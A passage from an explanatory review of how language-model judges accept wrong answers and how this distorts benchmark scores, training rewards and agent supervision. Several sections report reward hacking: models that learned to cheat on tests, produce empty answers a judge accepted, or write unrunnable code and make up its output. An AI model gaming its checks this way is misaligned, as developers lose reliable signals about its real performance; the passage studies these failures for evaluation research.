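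The researchers compared solvers only on problems that every solver had failed at least once. This keeps the comparison from depending on which problems each solver failed, but it may exaggerate the effect if some reference answers are wrong. When the reference answer is wrong, a strong solver is more likely to give the true answer, and a judge that accepts it will appear to have accepted a wrong one.

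Better solvers were generally better judges, especially on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. A stronger judge from another family did not always catch more mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B answered language-reasoning problems, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B each rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers, and GPT-4o rejected fewer than Qwen2.5-7B did.

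Andrade and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on their web tasks. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates appeared earlier. The last two columns, discrimination and criterion, are calculated from the TPR and TNR.

| Judge | Model behind the agent | Agent's success rate | TPR | TNR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 93% | 28% | 0.89 | −1.03 |
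| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 47% | 1.21 | −0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% | 63% | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 80% | 63% | 1.17 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 85% | 42% | 0.83 | −0.62 |

When the judge was weaker than the agent, its true negative rate (TNR) was 28%, compared with 47% when the same model did both jobs. The weaker judge was worse at telling success from failure, but its lenient threshold lowered its TNR more. Its TNR would rise to about 41% with Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold, but only to about a third with Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability to tell success from failure.

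Model family made little difference here. The agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o succeeded about equally often, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected 63% of each agent's failures.

### What a different model family can repair

Self-preference can't explain all of this false acceptance, because the judges in the web experiments were lenient even when judging an agent from another model family and without seeing the text it wrote. A judge that doesn't see the text can still share the agent's mistakes, since both models can misread the same screenshot.

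Using a judge from another model family can remove the extra leniency that models show toward their own answers. In the earlier version of the medical study, having other models judge the answers, instead of the model that wrote them, cut false acceptance by roughly 12–20%. Total judging errors fell by only 2–5%, which suggests that the other models also rejected more correct answers. Part of the drop in false acceptance therefore probably came from a stricter threshold.

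A judge from a different model family can't correct mistakes that most models make, and it may be a poor choice if it is much weaker than the solver. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors remained correlated across vendors, and between language models and specialised decision models, even with each vendor's higher-tier model. In many of those shared errors, the judges were too strict rather than too lenient. Adding judges has the same limitation. The ten judges tested by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

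Because the error rates depend on both models, Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of solver and judge against ground truth. A judge from a different company may still miss the solver's mistakes.

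## Inflated benchmark scores and their correction

When a benchmark relies on a judge, a model's score is the share of its outputs that the judge accepts. If a fraction $g$ of the outputs are correct, the judge will accept most of those and some of the others, so the pass rate it reports is

$$P = g \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-g)(1-\text{TNR})$$

The lenient judge from the section on measurement has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. With this judge, a model that is right 93% of the time scores 0.93 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.75, or 94.5%, and a model that is right half the time scores 85.5%. The judge therefore shrinks a true gap of 43 points to 9.

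Rearranging the formula shows where the gap went:

$$P = (1-\text{TNR}) + J g, \qquad J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

Here $J$ is Youden's $J$, which is 0.21 for this judge. A model that is always wrong scores 75% and a perfect model scores 96%, so each percentage point of true accuracy raises the score by about a fifth of a point.

Not every score is too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the true accuracy at which the error changes direction:

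$$g = \frac{1-\text{TNR}}{(1-\text{TNR}) + (1-\text{TPR})}$$

The lenient judge gives a correct score only to a model that is right 95% of the time. It overrates any model below that level and slightly underrates any model above it. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time scores 95.8%. The expression for the 95% level is identical to the leniency $P_+$ in the model of Thakur and colleagues.

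### Recovering the true accuracy

Solving the formula for $g$ undoes the distortion:

$$\hat g = \frac{P + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

A raw score of 85.5% becomes (0.855 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the judge's TPR and TNR from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with both human labels and the judge's verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* both work out the uncertainty that results. For large samples the variance is approximately

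$$\text{Var}(\hat g) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{P(1-P)}{n} + (1-g)^2\,\frac{\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + g^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs the judge scores, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the calibration set.

Dividing by 0.21 multiplies every sampling error by almost five. Suppose the lenient judge scores 1,000 outputs of a model that is right half the time. The raw score has a 95% margin of error of about ±2 points. The corrected score's margin is ±10 points even if the researchers know the judge's error rates exactly, and about ±24 points if they estimated them from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs. If they instead labelled 200 of the model's outputs themselves, the margin would be ±7 points.

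*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the conditions under which a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited outputs. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the corrected judge is more precise for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, though GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. GPT-5, the best judge in the study by Andrade and colleagues, would not meet it whatever the agent's success rate.

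The corrected intervals usually contain the true value, but they are wide. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, they contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time and were 18 to 27 points wide. The same paper gives an example in which about 200 calibration labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points for a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. That interval is narrow because the example's raw score of 30% equals the judge's false acceptance rate, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. At a raw score of 50%, the formula above gives an interval about 21 points wide with the same labels.

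A different estimator copes better with a poor judge. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from human labels on a sample of the tested model's own outputs and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

$$\hat g = \bar Y + \lambda\,(P - P_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample, $P_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's pass rate on that sample, and $P$ is its pass rate on the full set. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero as $J$ does, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate almost unchanged. In the example with 200 labels, the lenient judge would reduce the margin of error only from ±6.9 to about ±6.7 points, while a judge with GPT-5's error rates would reduce it to about ±5.6.

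### Impossible results

The 1978 formula can return an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. For the lenient judge, this happens whenever the raw score is below 75% or above 96%, either by chance or because the estimated error rates are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. On a film dataset, it estimated the TNR using only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

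*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a harder case, in which a judge looked for defects in the work of an agent that handles transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected defect rate for such a batch is zero or negative, no matter what the judge's error rates are.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval lay above 100%. This is probably because the paper applied the correction formula to the judges' accuracy instead of the share of answers they accepted. For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, that calculation always gives exactly 100%.

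The correction works well when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar pairs of comments among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. The model's TPR was 87% and its TNR 97%, so $J$ was 0.84 and the correction enlarged sampling error by only a fifth. The researchers obtained confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the papers and redrawing both error rates. One limitation they name is that the method assumes the same error rates for all pairs.

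### When error rates change from model to model

This assumption also makes the correction attractive for benchmarks. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, researchers can measure them once and reuse them, whereas PPI++ needs new labels for each model. The correction remains valid if a new model's accuracy differs from the old one's, but it fails if the new model's mistakes are easier or harder for the judge to catch.

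A judge's error rates often differ between agents, as the web experiments described earlier showed. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 47% for a strong agent, and 84% and 63% for a weaker one. The agents succeeded on 47% and 33% of tasks, so the pass-rate formula gives raw scores of about 70% and 53%. The raw gap is 18 points and the true gap is 14, because the judge was more lenient toward the stronger agent. If researchers corrected the weaker agent's score with the stronger agent's error rates, they would estimate a success rate of about −1%. Correcting the stronger agent's score with the weaker agent's error rates would give 71%.

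Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error from borrowing rates in this way. If model A's score is corrected with rates measured on model B, the estimate is off by

$$\frac{g_A\,(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) - (1-g_A)(\text{TNR}_A - \text{TNR}_B)}{J_B}$$

so a weak judge magnifies even a small mismatch.

Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without their final answers and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's, even though Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate.

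| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

When the correction assumes the same error rates for two models, it divides the difference between their raw scores by $J$, so it can't reverse a wrong ranking. Here it more than doubled the error. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the winner's lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

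Hiding the final answers may have made the judge unusually sensitive to how fully each model wrote out its reasoning, so this case may be extreme. But borrowing error rates also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the TPR, TNR and $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ with its confidence interval. If $J$ is low or differs between models, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than look for an estimator that gives a better result.

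### Majority, veto and regression

Jain and colleagues tried to make the scores more accurate by combining judges. They had 14 judges assess feedback from 14 models, and feedback from six of those models also had human labels. They measured each method by its maximum error, the largest difference between the estimated and true share of valid feedback for any model. For single judges, they reported a maximum error of 17.6 points, which came from a judge that underestimated Qwen Coder Plus's share at 75.2% when the human labels put it at 92.8%.

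A majority vote, which accepts an item if at least eight of the 14 judges do, had a maximum error of 14.8 points. Much of this error came from unreadable or missing verdicts, which made it harder to reach eight acceptances. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the maximum error fell to 4.8 points. However, the majority vote's TNR was only 19.2%, and guessing 91% for every model would have had a maximum error of about 4.5 points.

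The researchers then let a minority of judges reject an item. When any four judges could veto, the maximum error fell to 2.8 points and the TNR rose to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. They chose four using the human labels, so this method also needs labelled data.

The totals can be this accurate despite a TNR of 30.9% because the errors largely cancel. In 1,000 items with the same mix as the human-labelled feedback, about 924 are valid and 76 invalid. The veto wrongly rejects about 42 valid items and wrongly accepts about 53 invalid ones, so the pass rate is only about one point too high. Yet nearly two thirds of the rejected items are valid. How well the errors cancel also depends on the share of valid items. If only half of a model's feedback were valid, the same veto would give a pass rate of 82%.

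The most accurate method fits the pass-rate formula to all the models and judges at once:

1. Every judge assesses the feedback from every model, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 pass rates.
2. For each pass rate, the formula predicts a value from the model's true share of valid feedback and the judge's TPR and TNR. That makes 42 unknowns, one for each model and two for each judge.
3. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the 196 pass rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. The penalty for a wrong TNR has ten times the weight of the penalty for a wrong TPR.
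4. To score a new model, the researchers add its pass rates and run the search again.

Without any human labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. Pass rates alone can't determine both the judge's error rates and the models' accuracy, because different combinations fit them equally well. For example, pass rates of 94.5% and 85.5% could come from the lenient judge scoring models that are right 93% and 50% of the time, or from a perfect judge scoring models whose accuracy equals their pass rates.

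With labels for one model, the regression matched the veto, and with labels for five, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points. Comparing this with the veto's 2.8 overstates the improvement, because calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing. The 1.2 is therefore an average of single errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. The labels are also expensive, and the method assumes that each judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every model. All six labelled models had between 86.5% and 95.4% valid feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well the regression would work on a much weaker model.

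### Why more judges add so little

Shared mistakes limited how well a veto could work. If 14 judges each had a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and made their mistakes independently, a veto by any two would have a TPR of 89% and a TNR of 90%. But all 14 real judges accepted the same 26% of invalid items, so no voting rule could have achieved a TNR above 74%. Reaching 74% would have required letting any single judge veto an item, which would have lowered the TPR to about 58%, the share of valid items that all 14 accepted.

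A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

As the number of judges $k$ grows, the number of independent votes they are worth approaches $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the error correlation for 21 judge configurations that checked product data. It was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different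 families.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (same study) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open models (same study) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's panel was right on 72% of the items, compared with about 94% if the judges had erred independently. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others, although identifying the best judge requires labels. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error patterns, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Human annotators disagreed on many of the items,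 so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel provides, not how accurate it is. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, where judges chose between two answers, the three leading models had an effective number of 1.4 votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed panel of 11 had an effective number of 3.8 votes and was right 91.5% of the time. *SynthAVE* also found that its panel outperformed every individual judge. But counting each vote as separate evidence can exaggerate statistical significance. When Hossain and colleagues did this in comparisons of sets of 100 answer pairs, up to 28% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared once they counted each pair only once.

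### Accurate totals and unreliable verdicts

Another approach is to recalibrate the judge's confidence scores to match how often it is right. Andrade and colleagues tried this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that turns each score into a probability. This barely raised the TNR, because 74% of the scores were in the top tenth of the scale.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores and can't separate runs with the same score. It moved the large cluster of top scores to a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. This was about right, since the judge's error rates imply that 56% of the runs it accepted were successful. That probability can be used to estimate how many of those runs succeeded, but not which ones.

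Calibration helped more when the researchers replaced the confidence score with the share of "success" verdicts among eight samples, because runs that had looked identical now had different scores. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72%, and the excess in the judge's pass rate fell from 27 points to 6. The rise in the TNR to 68%, reported earlier, depended heavily on the threshold, and with a simple cutoff of 0.5 it was only 57%.

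The conditions were also close to ideal, because the researchers had reliable labels from the same benchmark, with a similar balance of successes and failures. They did not test whether the fitted curve works for other tasks. Each new run also still needed eight verdicts.

A correction can fix the total without changing any individual verdict. Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct and the lenient judge accepts 855. The 1978 formula recovers the true total of 500, but the judge's precision is still only 56%. Even an uncorrected total can be close to the truth when many verdicts are wrong. The catalogue judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false acceptances and 16 false rejections, yet its overall rate was off by only 4 points. An error of that size may be acceptable in a benchmark score, but a developer who trains a model on the accepted outputs needs to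 know which ones are wrong.

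## False acceptance in rewards, training data and retries

A developer who trains a model on accepted outputs can at least estimate how many of them are wrong. The calculation is simplest in odds, the number of correct candidates for every wrong one. If 30% of the candidates are correct, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The judge keeps a share TPR of the correct candidates and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

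$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{1-\text{TNR}}$$

Here $g$ is the share of candidates that are correct. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the formula from Bayes' rule for any check that a candidate has to pass.

A judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50% has a ratio of 1.8. If 30% of the candidates are correct, about 44% of the ones it accepts are correct. Raising the TNR to 90% would increase the ratio to 9 and the share of accepted candidates that are correct to 79%. Raising the TPR to 100% instead would increase that share to only 46%. The lenient judge from the section on measurement (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) has a ratio of 1.28, and 35% of the candidates it accepts are correct.

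A strict judge can therefore be a good filter. As a code reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 42% of the correct MBPP programs and 7% of the buggy ones, a ratio of 6. If 30% of the programs were correct, 72% of those it accepted would be correct, but it would accept fewer than one program in five. That matters little when it is simple to generate more candidates, though the accepted set may over-represent easy problems, where judges recognise correct answers more readily.

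The harm from the remaining wrong examples depends on what a model learns from them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which 1.2% of the training examples showed a model cheating on its tests. Two of the six models trained on these examples began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The examples can't be the only cause, since two of eight models that never saw them also learned to cheat, but the real performance of those two stopped improving and didn't collapse.

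### Verifier gain

A judge can also select answers while a system is in use. The solver keeps generating answers to a problem until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Some algebra brings back Youden's $J$:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - g = \frac{J\,g(1-g)}{P}$$

where $P$ is the share of candidates that the judge accepts. In the example above, the gain is 13.5 points at a TNR of 50% and 49 points at 90%.

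Lu and colleagues tested this prediction on all 144 pairings of 12 solvers with 12 judges. The solver had up to ten attempts at each problem, and if the judge rejected them all, the last one counted. The predicted gain correlated with the actual gain much more strongly with ten attempts than with three, as one would expect, since the formula describes unlimited attempts. For example, if the judge had a TPR and TNR of 90% and the solver were right 30% of the time, accuracy would be 58% with up to three attempts and 78% with up to ten, close to the limit of 79%.

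That calculation assumes the solver has the same 30% chance on every problem. Suppose instead that it always solves 30 of 100 problems and never solves the other 70. The judge's precision over one round is still 79%. But retrying the other 70 problems only produces more wrong answers until the judge accepts one, so final accuracy stays at 30%. Verifier gain is therefore safer for comparing judges than for forecasting a system's accuracy.

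### Why repeated checks add less and less

If a judge's errors were independent from one check to the next, each check an answer passed would multiply the odds that it was correct by the same ratio. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50%, passing five checks would multiply the odds by 19, and the share of correct answers would rise from 30% before the checks to 89% among those that passed all five.

Repeated checks by one judge fall short of this because the errors that pass the first check are the ones the judge is likely to accept again. If the judge has a 90% chance of accepting each of 50 wrong answers and a 10% chance of accepting each of another 50, the first check accepts 45 from the first group and 5 from the second, so its TNR is 50%. The second check accepts about 41 of those 50, so its TNR is 18%.

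*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a general formula for repeated checks. It assumes that each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check and that the judge never rejects a correct answer. Once an answer has passed $k$ checks, the odds that it is correct are the original odds divided by the average of $\alpha^k$ over wrong answers. In Han's example, half the candidates are correct, the judge accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

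| Checks passed | Wrong answers among those accepted, if errors are independent | With the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

If the judge accepts certain wrong answers every time, and these make up a share $b$ of all wrong answers, no number of checks can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by more than $1/b$. A group of different judges can have a similar limit. All 14 judges of student feedback accepted the same 26% of the invalid items and the same 58% or so of the valid ones, so requiring all of them to approve would multiply the odds by only about 2.2, compared with about 32 for 14 independent judges like the lenient one.

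More checks can even do harm, because false rejections accumulate too. In Han's example, the judge accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, so the first check helps. But among the answers it nearly always accepts, correct ones are rarer than wrong ones. Precision therefore rises over the first checks and then falls toward zero.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it suggests a simple way to estimate the correlation, which needs only two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers. The answers have to be the solver's own mistakes. Han cites a finding by Tsui (2025) that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output but caught the same errors when the errors came from outside.

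### Random errors in rewards

In reinforcement learning the verdict does not remove an answer but scores it, typically 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. A correct answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR. The difference is

$$\text{TPR} - (1-\text{TNR}) = J$$

With the lenient judge, correct answers receive on average 0.21 more reward than wrong ones, whereas the difference would be 1 with a perfect judge. The signal is weaker, but it still favors correct answers.

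A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question. It makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. False acceptance at a constant rate raises the average as well, so it cancels out and leaves the factor $J$. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the factor.)

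Leniency also makes more groups useless for training, because a group provides no learning signal if all its answers get the same reward. If each of eight answers has an even chance of being right, the lenient judge would approve all eight in about 29% of groups. A perfect judge would give all eight the same verdict in fewer than 1%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the model being trained learns if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise in the rewards reproduced the boundary at zero. Noise also lowered scores when $J$ was positive. Gupta and Joshi report that, at $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards.

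Other experiments with random errors found very different effects. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) measured losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Their training runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so a model that learned more slowly could not catch up.

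*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately on programming tasks. The table gives the highest average unit-test reward the model reached in each run.

| False rejection rate | False acceptance 5% | False acceptance 30% | False acceptance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Peak reward barely fell when the judge accepted half of all wrong programs, as long as it rarely rejected correct ones. But the paper warns against concluding from the table that one kind of error is preferable to the other, and nearly every cell comes from a single run. Peak reward also doesn't show whether the reward later declined. In the last cell, where both error rates were 50%, the verdict carried no information about correctness, yet the reward still peaked at 0.781. Much of that score must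 come from something other than the judge's information, perhaps from what the model could already do.

Uninformative rewards can look useful elsewhere too. When R. Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so a rising score in this literature is weak evidence that the judge was good enough.

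If the error rates are known and constant, a developer can correct the reward in the same way as a benchmark score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r - (1-\text{TNR})}{J}$$

Under the lenient judge, an approval would count as +1.19 and a rejection as −3.57. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, but individual rewards vary widely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes this kind of correction and another that needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected reward with real checkers. The second correction failed in an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026), even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

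### When some wrong answers always pass

The factor $J$ describes a judge that is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose the lenient judge instead always accepts a fixed three quarters of the wrong answers and always rejects the rest. Its TPR and TNR are the same as before, but the wrong answers it accepts now earn a reward of 1, more than the 0.96 that correct answers earn on average, so training will make those wrong answers more common.

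In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems, where the true answer is always known. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B against it for 500 steps. With the error-free checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors and systematic false rejections, even extreme ones, mostly just delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

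Systematic false acceptances were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the true answer, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. Halving the accepted range to only one side of the true answer lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made the final result worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

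In another test, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opener, the model stalled at 64% correct, compared with 86% under the clean checker. When it was a word from program code, the model fell to 0.6%. The model began to write code that it could not run and then made up the result, rather than simply inserting the word.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start of training and whether answers that show it are better or worse than average. If the behaviour is common and goes with wrong answers, rewarding it leads to collapse. If it goes with correct answers, the model learns it along with real skill and then stops improving. Rare behaviour that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear before it does damage. None of this is visible in the judge's average error rates before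 training.

When a perfect checker was used on one step in ten, progress was delayed instead of stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct work.

These errors were artificial, but model-based judges make similar ones. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems against a yes-or-no judge, and in five of ten runs the model ended up producing mostly empty answers, which the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the kinds of output that had fooled it prevented these collapses, though a new search still found other kinds that it accepted. Huang and colleagues found that, from about step 450 of training, a judge fine-tuned to write out its assessment gave rising rewards while the trained model's real performance fell. A judge that only output a score did not have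 this problem.

Training with a judge can go poorly even if the judge isn't open to such tricks. In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Yan and colleagues found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge that shares the model's mistakes would reward much the same answers as Zhu and Kang did when they replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. In their experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the share replaced grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

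Some false acceptances do little damage because the model can't produce them at will. In one experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing performance on new problems. But a judge's errors can change during training, since strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited at first, and 65% later.

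Nearly all these experiments concern mathematics, code or written answers. Gupta and Joshi found no study that used verdicts on agents' trajectories as training rewards, so the effect of agreement bias there can still only be inferred.

### Supervising an agent while it works

Andrade and colleagues tested judges that supervise an agent without retraining it. They compared the same agent working alone, with an ordinary judge, and with a judge that used self-grounded verification (SGV). In SGV, the judge describes what success requires before assessing the work.

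The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash in its normal mode. On VisualWebArena, the same model ran the agent, which had at most 30 steps, and the judge was called only when the agent declared itself finished. On OSWorld, the agent was UI-TARS-1.5, and the judge also checked progress every five steps. In the robot task, a robot had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a tool on it. The judge checked an image every 20 time steps and could trigger a new movement plan.

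| Task | No judge | Ordinary judge | Judge with SGV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| VisualWebArena, with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 36% | 40% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot task | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The web result is the strongest because it covers 910 tasks and averages three runs, and the weaker model shows the same pattern. However, the supervised agent also did more work, using 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times under the ordinary judge. None of the three conditions tests how much the agent would have gained from simply being told to check its work and continue.

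On OSWorld, the ordinary judge produced about half of the improvement, and the agent completed roughly eight more of the 369 tasks with SGV than with that judge. With SGV, checking every five steps worked slightly better than checking only at the end (26.5% against 24.9%), probably because this agent could quickly reach states it could not recover from.

The robot percentages represent 12, 8 and 16 successes out of 50 attempts each, so chance could explain the differences. Andrade and colleagues attribute the ordinary judge's poor result to too few new plans. But they counted 89 new plans with this judge and 88 without any judge, so a shortage of new plans can't be why success fell. However, more attempts got at least halfway with the ordinary judge (78%) than without it (68%).

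### Missed failures and harmless rejections

A false acceptance ends a web run, so the agent gets no chance to correct its mistake. With the ordinary judge, this happened in 30% of all tasks, which is more than half of the tasks the agent failed on its own.

With SGV, the judge's objections turned about 10% of all tasks from failure into success. In one task, the agent had found a product that closely matched the request but was not the cheapest. After the judge objected to this, the agent sorted the results by price and chose the right item.

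Missed failures can't explain the whole difference between the two judges. The ordinary judge objected to failed runs in about 25% of all tasks, yet the success rate rose by only one point. SGV's TNR of 71% implies that it objected to failed runs in about 39% of all tasks, and the agent repaired roughly a quarter of those. The ordinary judge may mostly have caught runs the agent couldn't repair, or its feedback may have been less useful than SGV's, since a judge that has just described how to complete a task is well placed to name the missing step. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

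An agent can also fail after getting good feedback. In another task, the judge correctly told the agent to work out the shipping costs before leaving a review, but the agent made a series of mistakes and never recovered.

False rejections did less harm because the agent could try again. SGV's judge wrongly rejected successful work in 7.4% of tasks. The agent still succeeded in most of these (6.6% of all tasks), and the rejection turned a success into a failure in only 0.8%. A gain of ten points minus this loss of 0.8 roughly accounts for the rise from 45% to 54%.

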